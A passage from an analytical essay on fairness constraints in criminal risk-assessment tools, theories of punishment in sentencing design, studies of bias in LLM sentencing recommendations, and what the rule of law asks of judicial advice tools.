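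|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| 40% | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| 20% | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The loss is 15 times the difference between the true risk of the people released from group A and the true risk of the people jailed in their place. If the true risk of those released is 40%, the loss halves, and if it is 20%, the loss disappears. Below 20%, detaining equal numbers would prevent more crime than following the records. The county would not see this in its own figures, because the arrest rate would still be 60%.

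A biased record does not by itself make equal numbers the right remedy. If the county somehow learned that the true figure was 40%, it could correct the scores. If it wanted to fill 70 places, it would still detain all 50 people in group A's riskier half before anyone with a 20% risk. A county with a threshold of 50% would release all 50, because each person's risk is below the threshold, whereas the equal-numbers rule releases only 15 people from group A.

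The records err in different directions for different offences. For drugs, the evidence of over-arrest is strong. For violence, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined almost 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each either Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was widest for robbery and aggravated assault and small for murder and rape.

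Most of this gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% of them led to an arrest. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

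If the same pattern held in the invented county, the records would understate group A's risk, and equality would lead to more than six additional offences. At a true risk of 70%, there would be 7.5. It would be hasty to conclude this about any real county, because the study covers only crimes that police knew about, can't identify wrongful arrests, and didn't include Florida among its 16 states. Still, its findings make it hard to assume that violent arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' risk everywhere. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that arrest is a doubtful measure of violent offending, because the chance of arrest varies so much by place and by crime. For example, a tool trained on arrests will badly underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of the recorded rapes led to an arrest.

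### The argument that the cost is overstated

The strongest argument against a trade-off is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that a fairness constraint may make a tool worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, a constraint that lowers their risk scores could correct the resulting error. On this view, the constraint does not reduce public safety unless it corrects for more than the bias in the arrest data, which the paper accepts is possible.

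Estimates suggest that Black and white Americans are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate of white people. If records in the invented county likewise doubled the apparent risk of group A's riskier half, its true risk would be 30%, and detaining equal numbers would still lead to 1.5 more offences. The records would have to triple the apparent risk for there to be no increase. A milder constraint could avoid an increase with less bias, but nobody can tell how strict a constraint to choose without an estimate of the bias for the particular offence and place.

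Cofone and Khern-am-nuai support the argument with two experiments on ProPublica's COMPAS files. In the first, they compared Black people with otherwise similar people in three ways. One method gives extra weight to underrepresented kinds of people, another matches individuals, and the third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to group similar people. They estimate that being Black raised a person's score by 12% to 19%. They say these estimates account for criminal history. However, the variables summarised in their appendix include age, sex, marital status and custody status, but no count of earlier arrests or convictions. If the comparison left those out, differences in people's records may explain some of the gap.

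Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a logistic regression on the file and compared its racial disparity with that of the original scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to count as high risk under the original scores (a ratio of 0.4821, where 1 means equal treatment) and 2.66 times as likely under the new model's predictions (0.3755). They conclude that AI models amplify the bias in their training data, and that COMPAS probably does so by at least as much.

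The conclusion about COMPAS doesn't follow, because the file holds scores that COMPAS had already produced for people in Broward County, not the data it was trained on. The experiment therefore shows what happens when someone trains a second model to imitate COMPAS, not what COMPAS did to the data its makers used. Some amplification is also normal when a model has to give a yes-or-no answer. If 60 of 100 people with one profile have high scores, and 30 of 100 people with another profile do, a model that sees only the profiles will be most accurate if it classes everyone in the first group as high risk and no one in the second, which turns a difference of 60% to 30% into one of 100% to 0%.

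### Reading the accuracy figures

In the second experiment, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai fitted a range of models that balanced accuracy against demographic parity. Compared with the most accurate model, the one closest to parity was 30.93% less accurate for Black people and 4.51% less accurate for everyone else. These are relative changes, so accuracy for Black people fell from 76% to 52.5%. Accuracy here seems to mean agreement with COMPAS's own labels, since the article uses a separate file to identify who was rearrested. If so, the 30.93% drop doesn't measure how much worse the model predicts crime, or even arrests.

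The article labels its rearrest results inconsistently. It first defines a "positive" prediction as high risk, but its conclusion describes false positives as high-risk people mistakenly classed as low risk, which would make "positive" mean low risk. The counts in the appendix make sense only on the second definition. On the first, 71% of the non-Black people and 58% of the Black people would have reoffended, which reverses the pattern in ProPublica's Broward County figures. On the second, the shares are 29% and 42%. The counts below, for the 1,244 people in the test, use the second definition.

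| | Most accurate model | Model closest to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people classed as high risk, out of 621 | 218 | 14 |
| Other people classed as high risk, out of 623 | 82 | 9 |
| Reoffenders classed as low risk, out of 441 | 231 | 421 |
| Other people needlessly classed as high risk, out of 803 | 90 | 3 |

The second model comes close to parity by classing almost everybody as low risk. Compared with the first, it labels as high risk 190 fewer people who reoffended and 87 fewer who did not. A county should prefer it only if wrongly labelling someone as high risk is more than about twice as bad as missing someone who reoffends. That view is defensible if the label leads to jail, but it concerns liberty and safety rather than racial equality, and the county could act on it by raising the threshold for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed, so their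 figures isolate the effect of equality, whereas these figures also include the effect of labelling 277 fewer people as high risk.

When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used equalised odds instead, accuracy fell by only 6.11% for Black people and rose by 1.60% for others. Measured against recorded reoffending, accuracy hardly changed for either group. The adjusted model missed 110 more reoffenders and wrongly classed 102 fewer people as high risk. But it didn't equalise the odds, perhaps because the researchers had fitted it to COMPAS's labels. It still wrongly classed 7.5% of the Black people who didn't reoffend as high risk, compared with 2.7% of the others.

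The experiments don't show that racial equality can be achieved without reducing public safety, and the parity result suggests a large loss of safety if recorded reoffending is anywhere near the truth. The argument about arrest records doesn't depend on these experiments. It gives good reason to doubt the 9% from Broward County as a measure of the effect on safety, but not to assume that the effect is zero. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also draw on work by Emily Black and others, who find that several models can nearly always predict about equally well while differing in how they treat each race. When such models exist, a builder can choose one that reduces the disparity without meaningfully reducing accuracy, though none of them may reach parity.

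### Programmes where equality cost almost nothing

Better evidence for a small trade-off comes from programmes that offer help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four decisions in which an organisation could reach only a limited number of cases:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
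- San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The fourth case was a hypothetical service for 1,000 school projects that might fail to attract donations on a crowdfunding site.

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy by the share of selected cases that turned out to need help. They counted the programme as fair if it reached the same share of the cases in need in each group, which means equal false negative rates. The most accurate models were far from fair. In Johnson County, among people in need, they identified white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people. The researchers then used past data to set a separate threshold for each group and tested the thresholds on later cases. The racial gap in Johnson County nearly disappeared,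 and accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings.

In the invented county, this measure fell from 60% to 51%, because 42 of the 70 detainees would have offended under the single threshold and 36 under equal numbers. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that their losses were smaller because the programmes selected only the cases at the top of the list, where many people just below the cutoff also need help. For example, if Johnson County replaced 50 of its 500 people with 50 others whose risk was ten percentage points lower, it would reach five fewer people who need help, a loss of one percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a programme reaches further down its list, or when the data predict much less well for one group. Detaining 30% of all defendants, as in the Broward County study, probably reaches further down.

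The fairness standard also suited programmes that offer support, which do most harm by missing people who need it. A court that jails people also has to worry about those it jails needlessly, and Rodolfa and colleagues didn't test whether false positive rates could be equalised with as little loss of accuracy.

### Unequal pasts and unequal predictions

Johnson County used predictions of who would go to jail to decide whom to support, which is close to what Mayson, a prominent critic of fairness constraints, recommends. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) argues that the racial disparity in risk scores comes from prediction itself. Any forecast relies on the future resembling the past, so if the police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will give them higher scores. A judge who predicts from experience also relies on the past, but less precisely,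 and people are less likely to notice.

If this is right, none of the usual remedies solves the problem. Removing inputs that correlate with race makes the forecast less accurate, and a disparity remains as long as the forecast has some accuracy. Rejecting algorithms returns the decision to judges, whose disparities are harder to see. Adjusting the scores to equalise outcomes requires knowing how far arrests differ from actual offending, and Mayson thinks we generally don't know this. Without that knowledge, the adjusted scores would no longer match the arrest records, and no one could show that they matched actual offending. This is a problem for Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who need to know the size of the bias to say that a constraint doesn't overcorrect for it.

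They could reply that leaving the scores alone also assumes a size for the bias, namely zero, which is implausible for drug arrests. Mayson would instead have courts predict only serious crime, and only where the data fairly represent who commits it. In her view, if nobody can measure a risk without racial distortion, the state should not use it to justify coercion. Her approach gives up whatever safety a distorted forecast provides, which may not be much for minor drug offences but could matter for robbery.

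Where the data are good enough, Mayson would keep the score unchanged but respond to high scores with support instead of restraint whenever possible. A defendant with a high score would then get drug treatment or a place to live, for example, and the racial disparity in scores would direct more help to Black defendants. She argues that in the long run, support would also reduce the conditions that make people risky. But some defendants are too dangerous to release with support alone. The choice of thresholds would still matter for them, though it would affect fewer people.

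### What makes the trade-off large or small

When the number of detainees stays the same, the loss of safety equals the number of swaps between detained and released defendants multiplied by the average difference in their true risk. In the invented county, 15 swaps with an average difference of 40 percentage points led to six more offences. The loss is therefore large when a standard requires many swaps between people with very different risks. Demographic parity tends to require such swaps when one group contains many more high-risk people than the other and the jail holds a large share of all defendants.

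Partial equality can sacrifice much less public safety than full equality. Suppose defendants are spread evenly across the risks near the threshold, and a county moves from one threshold to two. If it then halves the distance between the two thresholds, it halves both the number of people who trade places and the average difference in their risk. The loss of safety falls to a quarter, while the reduction in the racial gap falls only to about half. This is a reason to specify a tolerance, such as the three percentage points in the bail tool's specification, rather than exact equality. The invented county is an exception because it has nobody between 20% and 60%, so every trade adds the same amount of risk.

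There is no trade-off if the two groups have the same distribution of risk, because a single threshold already treats them alike. Equal average risk isn't enough, because if one group has more people at both extremes, more of its members will be above a high threshold. Better prediction removes the trade-off for some standards of equality but not others. A tool that predicted everyone's conduct perfectly would satisfy equalised odds without reducing public safety. But if the invented county still had to detain 35 people from each group, it would release five of the 40 people in group A who it knew would offend and jail seven people in group B who it knew would not.

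Sometimes equality and safety improve together. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a tool that sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every white defendant the average score of 20%. A county that uses it to detain everyone above 30% will detain only Black defendants. Suppose that 20 in every 100 defendants in both groups have a 40% risk. If the tool's builders collect the information they had ignored, the county will also detain 20 of every 100 white defendants, which will prevent about eight more offences. The detention rates will become equal, but more people will be in jail.

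A county may also find no trade-off when it compares a new tool with its current judges instead of with the best possible tool. In the New York simulations, a model reduced both crime and racial disparity by correcting the judges' mistakes about risk. A county whose judges make similar mistakes could adopt a tool with a fairness constraint and have less crime than it does now, though somewhat more than it would with an unconstrained tool.

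## Which theory of punishment should a sentencing tool serve?

The calculations so far treat crime prevention as the only reason to lock someone up. That is roughly right before trial, when a court may not punish anyone. After a conviction the judge may also punish, and people disagree about what punishment is for. Two judges who both want justice and agree on how likely a burglar is to reoffend may still want different sentences for him.

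### Four purposes without a ranking

According to the desert theory, also called retributivism, a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime and how much the offender is to blame for it. Deterrence means using the threat of punishment to discourage the offender, and others who hear about his sentence, from committing crimes. Incapacitation means keeping him where he can't commit crimes against the public. Rehabilitation means changing him so that he stops offending.

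American federal law includes all four. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3553, a court must impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve several purposes. *Sentencing Factors*, a handout from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, lists them as just punishment that reflects the seriousness of the offence, adequate deterrence, protection from the defendant's further crimes, and any training or treatment he needs. Each purpose may call for a different sentence. A year might be enough for just punishment, for example, while protecting the public might take six. The phrase "not greater than necessary" doesn't settle which purpose comes first.

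English judges have a similar list. The *Sentencing Act 2020* requires them to have regard to punishment, the reduction of crime, rehabilitation, protection of the public and reparation to victims. In March 2026 Parliament added that protecting the public includes protecting victims of crime, but it still didn't rank the purposes. LexisNexis' *Sentencing powers*, a guide for lawyers, advises the court to consider which of the five it is pursuing in each case. Other sections of the Act favour desert. The judge must assess seriousness by the offender's culpability and the harm he caused, intended or might have foreseen, and a prison term must generally be the shortest that is commensurate with that seriousness. A builder can therefore find some priorities in English law, but no formula for combining all five purposes.

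### One burglary, four answers

Suppose a 19-year-old with two convictions for theft breaks into an empty house and takes a laptop and some jewellery. His age and record affect the sentence differently under each theory.

| Purpose | His age | His record | What a tool would have to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Reduces his blame | Adds a little blame, or none | How blameworthy he is |
| Deterrence | May make threats less effective | Suggests earlier sentences didn't deter him | How much crime a longer sentence would discourage |
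| Incapacitation | Raises his predicted risk | Raises his predicted risk | What he would do if free |
| Rehabilitation | Improves his prospects of reform | Shows which programmes have failed | Which programme would change him most |

A risk score estimates only what a defendant would do if free. A designer who converts the score directly into months in prison has therefore chosen incapacitation as the purpose of punishment, perhaps without noticing. Even for that purpose the score is incomplete, because people tend to commit less crime as they get older. A ten-year sentence would keep the defendant in prison through years when he might have stopped committing crimes anyway.

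Retributivists disagree about how much his two convictions should count. *Limiting Excessive Prison Sentences* (2008) reports that some consider earlier crimes irrelevant to blame, because the offender has already served the sentences for them, while others think they increase it modestly. English judges must treat a relevant conviction as aggravating if they reasonably can, given its age and its similarity to the current offence. A tool that weights the two convictions to best predict rearrest may count them far more heavily than any retributivist would.

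A sentence also does things that its length in months doesn't measure. In *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, the Sentencing Council for England and Wales observes that victims need to feel that the court has recognised the harm done to them, which a harsher sentence doesn't necessarily achieve. The householder might prefer a short sentence with a careful explanation to a longer one that the judge hands down in two minutes.

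### Youth as mitigation and as risk

American courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. The Supreme Court barred the death penalty for juveniles in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) and mandatory life without parole for them in *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), partly because it considered juveniles less culpable than adults. Those rulings cover only people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, but several states also provide for more lenient treatment of young adults up to 21 or 25. Yet the impulsiveness that makes a 19-year-old less blameworthy also makes him more likely to reoffend.

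In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) measured how much age drives the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. The COMPAS formula is secret, so they inferred the influence of age from 4,020 Broward County cases in ProPublica's files. They used regressions to predict each defendant's score, rather than his later conduct, from seven factors: age, current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests, prior imprisonment, race and gender. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores each factor could explain.

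Age alone explained 57% of the variation. The current charge and all the measures of criminal history together explained about 20%, and race and gender together about 10%. These shares overlap, so Stevenson and Slobogin also checked how much each factor added once the other six were in the model. Age added 48 percentage points, and no other factor added more than five. Age alone explained only 27% of the variation in the COMPAS score for reoffending of any kind.

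The 57% describes differences in scores among these defendants, not the share of any one person's score that comes from his age. Only 7% of them had been in a Florida prison, and criminal history would probably explain more in a group with longer records. The files also lacked employment, which COMPAS counts and which varies with age. Stevenson and Slobogin think this hardly matters in practice, because young people get higher scores however age enters the formula. They also report that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds on average. That ratio is less meaningful, because they added five points to every score to make the numbers positive, and a different constant would have given a different ratio.

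Stevenson and Slobogin worry mainly about how judges interpret the score. They describe James, an 18-year-old charged with possessing marijuana, and Carl, a 40-year-old charged with aggravated assault who has already been to prison and has a conviction for armed robbery. The two could well get the same violence score. "High risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of character, which may be fair to Carl, but James gets the label largely because he is 18. A judge who doesn't know this may punish James more severely for his youth, which should reduce his blame. Stevenson and Slobogin propose showing judges the three factors that contributed most to each score. For James, these are his age, his pending charge and a missed court date.

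Their remedy gives the judge the information she needs to weigh youth herself, but no guidance on how much weight to give it. Courts differ on this. Stevenson and Slobogin cite Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn's review of about 60 studies, in which 40% of the studies found longer sentences for older offenders and 57% found shorter ones.

### A range set by desert

The most influential way to combine the purposes is limiting retributivism, which the criminologist Norval Morris developed. *Assessing Risk* explains that, in his theory, desert can't determine one correct sentence but can rule out sentences that are too severe. Within the range of what Morris called "not undeserved" punishment, a judge may consider risk and other practical aims. In *Punishment Purposes* (2005), Richard Frase describes a version in which desert also sets a lower limit, and says that most states with sentencing guidelines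 have adopted some form of the theory.

A designer could not encode this by adding points for blame to points for risk. Suppose the burglar deserves between one and three years, and a tool starts at 12 months and adds a month for each percentage point of risk. At a 60% risk it would recommend six years, twice the most he deserves. Changing the weights would only move the problem to a different level of risk. The designer should make desert a constraint, in three steps:

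1. Set the range from the offence, the harm and the offender's culpability, without using the risk score.
2. Choose a starting point within the range, and the level and kind of risk that justify going above it.
3. Reject any recommendation above the upper limit, whatever the risk.

Slobogin proposes a rule of this kind in *Preventive Justice*. The state would have to release an offender at the low end of his sentencing range unless a statistical tool showed a high risk of violent crime. The burglar would leave after one year if the tool predicted only more thefts, and could be held for up to three if it predicted violence. Slobogin expects this system to reduce prison populations significantly, because release would be the default.

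The burglar's age would still count twice, once in setting his range and once in assessing his risk. Suppose a 40-year-old with the same record deserves two to five years for the same burglary, and the designer sets a lower range of one to three years for the 19-year-old because of his youth. The older man leaves after two years if his risk is low, while the younger man may stay for three if his age puts him above the risk threshold. Both sentences are within their ranges, but the man who is less to blame may serve a year longer.

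To detect such cases, the designer could rescore the 19-year-old as if he were 40. If his score then falls below the threshold, his age is keeping him in prison. She could then have the tool recommend release at the low end, accepting that some of the young men released will commit violent crimes. Or she could show the judge both scores. Retributivists would probably prefer the first option, while a judge who gives more weight to public safety would want to see the score for his actual age.

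The court's options also depend on whether desert sets a lower limit on punishment. If it sets only an upper limit, the court could send the burglar to a training programme instead of prison. But if he deserves at least a year in prison, the court would have to imprison him even if the programme would prevent more crime.

### Who sets the range?

*Preventing Undeserved Punishment* (McLeod, 2024) describes critics who call desert too amorphous, malleable and arbitrary to limit sentences. If reasonable people could think the burglary deserves anything from six months to ten years, the sentence will depend almost entirely on the risk score. Other theorists, such as Andrew von Hirsch, think desert should fix the sentence as precisely as possible. If desert allows only 18 to 20 months, the score will hardly matter.

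Defenders can reply that people needn't agree on an exact range to rule out extreme sentences. Few would say that stealing a laptop and some jewellery deserves 20 years in prison. This is a good reply to the claim that desert imposes no limits, but a designer still has to enter a minimum and a maximum sentence. She might take them from sentences that courts already impose, but McLeod thinks many American sanctions far exceed what offenders deserve. If so, a range based on them would repeat the excess. The numbers should therefore come from an explicit judgment about blame, even if past sentences provide a starting point.

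### Sentenced for what others did

Suppose the tool gives the burglar a 40% risk of violence because 40 out of every 100 people like him committed a violent crime. If the court keeps all 100 in prison for two more years, 60 of them lose that time although they would not have committed a violent crime. Each of the 60 could say that he is in prison for what others like him did. When a Wisconsin court considered Eric Loomis's COMPAS score, he similarly argued that a sentence based on group data wasn't individualised.

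Defenders of risk assessment reply that a judge without a tool also generalises, perhaps from angry, unemployed men she has seen before. *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing* (2016), by John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, lists a ban on inferences from groups to individuals and the confusion of risk with blame among the problems facing the field. Limiting retributivists can add that the extra two years fall within what the burglar deserves for this crime, so they are not punishment for a future one.

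The reply about judges shows that avoiding tools doesn't avoid group data, but not that such data should affect the length of a sentence, since a judge could set the sentence by desert alone and make no forecast. The argument from the range is stronger, but it is still open to an objection about equality. Frase acknowledges that using risk this way gives equally culpable offenders different sentences, though he still favours a hybrid system.

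Christopher Lewis goes further, arguing that risk-based sentencing would be unjust even if limiting retributivism were correct, tools reliably predicted each individual's risk, and courts used them only to shorten sentences. Under such a system, the burglar's sentence might be no longer than before, but an equally blameworthy man would serve less time because he was 45.

### Consistency in Virginia

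Virginia has used risk assessment at sentencing for years. Its guidelines recommend that judges divert nonviolent offenders from prison if the tool rates them as low risk. According to Stevenson and Slobogin, an 18-year-old scored 21 points more than an otherwise identical 50-year-old on the 2017 worksheets for fraud and larceny, while three or more adult felony convictions added 15 points.

This tool is consistent in that every 18-year-old gets the same points for his age. Whether it treats like cases alike depends on what makes them alike. For someone who wants equal sentences for equal risk, adding the 21 points is part of treating like cases alike. A retributivist would say that two thieves who stole the same amount and have the same record should not receive different sentences because the younger one is statistically more dangerous, and that, if anything, the younger man should get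 the lighter sentence.

Virginia judges may depart from the recommendation, which lets them consider circumstances that the worksheet leaves out. They can do this well only if they know what the score has already counted. In a 2018 survey, 29% of the judges said they were very familiar with their risk tool, while 22% said they were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who doesn't know the tool well might reduce a young thief's sentence because of his age without realising that his age had kept him out of the low-risk group.

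Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied how Virginia judges responded to the advice. Age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from it, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, and all except race were associated with more lenient sentences. Leniency towards a high-risk 19-year-old may reflect an omitted payoff (an aim that the score doesn't measure) if the judge thinks the teenager is less to blame. The finding on race is more worrying, because no theory of punishment makes race a reason for a different sentence.

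The English rules show how a designer might leave room for individual treatment. A judge must follow the relevant sentencing guidelines and stay within the range for the offence, unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. A tool could likewise recommend a range and ask the judge for a reason when she goes outside it. The reasons would help the designer distinguish unusual cases from those in which the tool left out a fact it should have considered.

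### Sentences recommended by language models

LLMs can read about circumstances that don't fit on a worksheet, so they might seem able to combine consistency with individual treatment. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study treats as evidence that the models could be more accurate.

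That conclusion needs another assumption. A model that always gave the judges' average sentence would miss the right sentence by no more than the judges do on average, whatever the right sentence is. A model that is only near the average can miss by more. Suppose half the judges give two years and half give six, while the model always gives five. The model is closer to the average of four than any of the judges, but if the right sentence is two years, it is wrong by three years and the judges are wrong by two on average. The study is better evidence of consistency than of justice, and its two cases can't show whether the models would respond properly to the differences among a hundred cases.

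A second study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), used real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' sentences, were similar in severity, and were consistent across runs and models.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, got much worse results with Chinese cases. They made 177,100 versions of 1,100 court documents by changing one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth or the level of the court, and asked 16 models for sentences. On average, changing a fact that should have made no difference altered the sentence in more than 15% of the documents, even with the models set to be as predictable as possible. The sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average. The average error was 219% of the real sentence, so many must have been far too long, since a sentence can't be more than 100% too short.

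The errors also followed patterns. In 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting, more facts had a significant effect than chance would explain. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally got shorter sentences, and where household registration mattered, people registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. Earlier research had found similar patterns among human judges. The models that came closest to the real sentences were also the most biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. Most of the 16 were small or mid-sized models that don't reason step by step, so the five-year error may be a poor guide to how accurate the best current systems are. But the link between accuracy and bias suggests that training a model to match past sentences could also make it more biased.

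A model's stated reasons may not reveal such patterns. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* examined 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six LLMs and found that heterosexual defendants got longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. Adding general legal principles to the instructions reduced the difference but didn't remove it. No explanation mentioned sexual orientation, so a builder has to change the fact being tested and compare the sentences, as both studies did.

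In that test, changing the defendant's sexual orientation should not change the sentence, but whether age should matter depends on the theory of punishment. If the builder changes the burglar's age from 40 to 19, a retributivist would expect a shorter sentence, while someone who cares most about incapacitation might expect a longer one. Hu and colleagues included age among the facts they tested for bias, although they excluded some crimes where the law might make a fact relevant. A builder who wants age to make no difference has decided that youth neither reduces blame nor justifies longer imprisonment, a view few judges hold.

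## What does the rule of law ask of a machine that advises judges?

Suppose a court buys a sentencing recommender that always gives the same sentence for the same file but never gives a reason. Someone who has watched judges give very different sentences for the same crime may think it a great improvement. A burglar facing four years in prison may want to know why it isn't two. Both could appeal to the rule of law, roughly the ideal that people should be governed by law rather than by the will of whoever holds office.

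Legal philosophers disagree about what the rule of law requires. Formal accounts require laws to take a certain form and officials to follow them. Procedural accounts add requirements for how courts treat the people who appear before them, and substantive accounts add limits on what laws may do to people.

### Fuller's eight requirements

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways to fail to make law, each corresponding to a requirement. He was writing about laws, but if judges usually follow a tool, the factors it counts affect people much as legal rules do. These invented examples show how a sentencing tool could fail each requirement.

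| Law should be | How a sentencing tool could fail |
|---|---|
| General | The builders add an exception for one notorious defendant |
| Public | The company keeps the factors secret |
| Prospective | A new factor counts against people for crimes they committed before the update |
| Clear | The published criteria mention only "all relevant circumstances" |
| Free of contradictions | A man scores worse if he misses work to attend treatment, and worse if he misses treatment to work |
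| Possible to obey | The tool shortens sentences only for people who finish a course that has no places left |
| Stable | The company retrains the tool every week, and the sentences shift each time |
| Congruent with what officials do | The tool adds six months for burglaries on a Sunday, though no law mentions the day |

Consistency isn't enough to satisfy the last requirement, congruence. The recommender could add six months to the sentence for every burglary committed on a Sunday and still be wrong in law.

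Fuller thought that the requirements respect people as agents who can understand and follow rules. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based a similar list on the idea that law must be able to guide people's behaviour. His list includes independent courts and fair hearings, which he often justified on the ground that people can't be guided by laws that judges misapply. Double Aspect's *Administrative Law's Virtues and Vices* (2018) explains that Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife. A knife must be sharp to be useful, but being sharp doesn't mean it is used for good. McIlwaine, in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*, quotes Raz as accepting that a state built on racial segregation and the denial of human rights could, in principle, conform to the rule of law better than Western democracies do.

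A builder who follows Raz would therefore specify racial equality separately from the rule of law. The dispute over COMPAS's error rates would then concern equality, and the secrecy of its formula would concern the rule of law.

A formal account of the rule of law would require a tool to apply published rules, keep them stable and announce changes in advance. The recommender that gives no reasons might come close if anyone could use it. A lawyer could enter a client's file before the client pleads guilty and see what sentence the tool would recommend, which is more guidance than most defendants get. But people can't check every choice in their lives with a sentencing tool, and without reasons they can't use one recommendation to predict the next.

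A builder could go further and publish the whole tool as a table, with an entry such as "burglary of an empty house, two previous convictions: 18 months". Few designs would satisfy the formal account better. But the table conflicts with the procedural account, because nothing a lawyer says about the burglar could change the entry.

### Hearings and arguments

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, observes that people who demand the rule of law are often demanding a court that will listen to them. Advocates for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted hearings at which their clients could answer the evidence against them. Fuller's list contains almost nothing about this, so Waldron proposes a second list. Before the government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on anyone, that person should have:

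- a hearing before an impartial tribunal, with a legally trained and independent judge
- a lawyer, and time to prepare
- the right to be present, to confront witnesses and to present evidence
- some assurance that the government gathered its evidence properly
- the right to argue about what the law means and how it applies
- reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments
- a right of appeal.

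Waldron bases his argument for the list on dignity. A person has his own view of how the law applies to him, so applying a law to him is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Waldron therefore criticises philosophers who define courts only by their output. A secret tribunal that never heard the accused could satisfy such a definition.

A tool that gives judges unexplained recommendations fails Waldron's procedural test for the rule of law because it gives no reasons and doesn't consider arguments. His list of harms that require a hearing includes stigma, so one could argue that a "high risk" label itself calls for a hearing, even if the judge later ignores it. To pass the test, a tool would have to show both sides its inputs and recommendation before the hearing, accept corrections, and respond to each side's main arguments.

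Allowing arguments to change the recommendation makes it harder to predict. Suppose a lawyer persuades the tool that taking a bicycle from an open carport isn't burglary. Her client benefits, but nobody could have learned this reading from the published rules. Waldron concedes that argument makes law less certain and thinks the tension is largely unavoidable. But he argues that a person who values freedom enough to want clear rules will also want to argue when someone accuses him of breaking one. Law also contains standards, such as reasonable care, which rely on people to think for themselves. Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law* says a theme of his later essays is that the rule of law depends on standards as much as on rules.

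### Human rights

Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, defended a much broader account in *The Rule of Law* (2010), under which the law must also protect fundamental human rights. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, says Bingham's account covers nearly all the main qualities of a good legal system. On Bingham's account, a segregated state with clear, public and stable laws lacks the rule of law, and a tool that applied those laws faithfully would help the state do wrong.

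A tool built on the substantive account of the rule of law would have to check its recommendations against human rights as well as statutes. Suppose a statute requires 20 years in prison for a third theft, and the builders design the tool to refuse to recommend any grossly disproportionate sentence. This satisfies the substantive account but violates the formal one, because the tool recommends a different sentence from the one the published law requires. The conflict is milder in a country whose constitution already forbids such sentences, since the tool can cite the constitution. Where no law forbids them, a software company would be overriding the legislature.

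Human rights can also conflict with procedure. A tool that showed each side every document behind its recommendation would help a defendant answer the case against him, but it might also show a violent husband his wife's new address.

Raz objected that if the rule of law means the rule of good law, explaining it requires a complete social philosophy and the term has no use of its own. Tasioulas agrees, since we already have the concept of justice. People who build these tools have a practical reason to agree. If they put every good quality under one heading, they can't record which one they gave up when two conflict. But if the rule of law doesn't require good law, a company could truthfully advertise that its tool upholds the rule of law while the tool helps to enforce segregation.

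### Essentially contested concepts

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define the rule of law. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) explained how a dispute like this can be endless without being confused. He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or referees, where the team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters believe it plays best. They are still arguing about the same game, because every team learned it from the same admired predecessors and claims to continue the best of how they played.

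Gallie thought that art and democracy work like this championship. To call something a democracy is to praise it for an achievement with several parts. People can reasonably rank those parts differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as success. People who use the concept also know that others contest their use of it, and they have some grasp of why.

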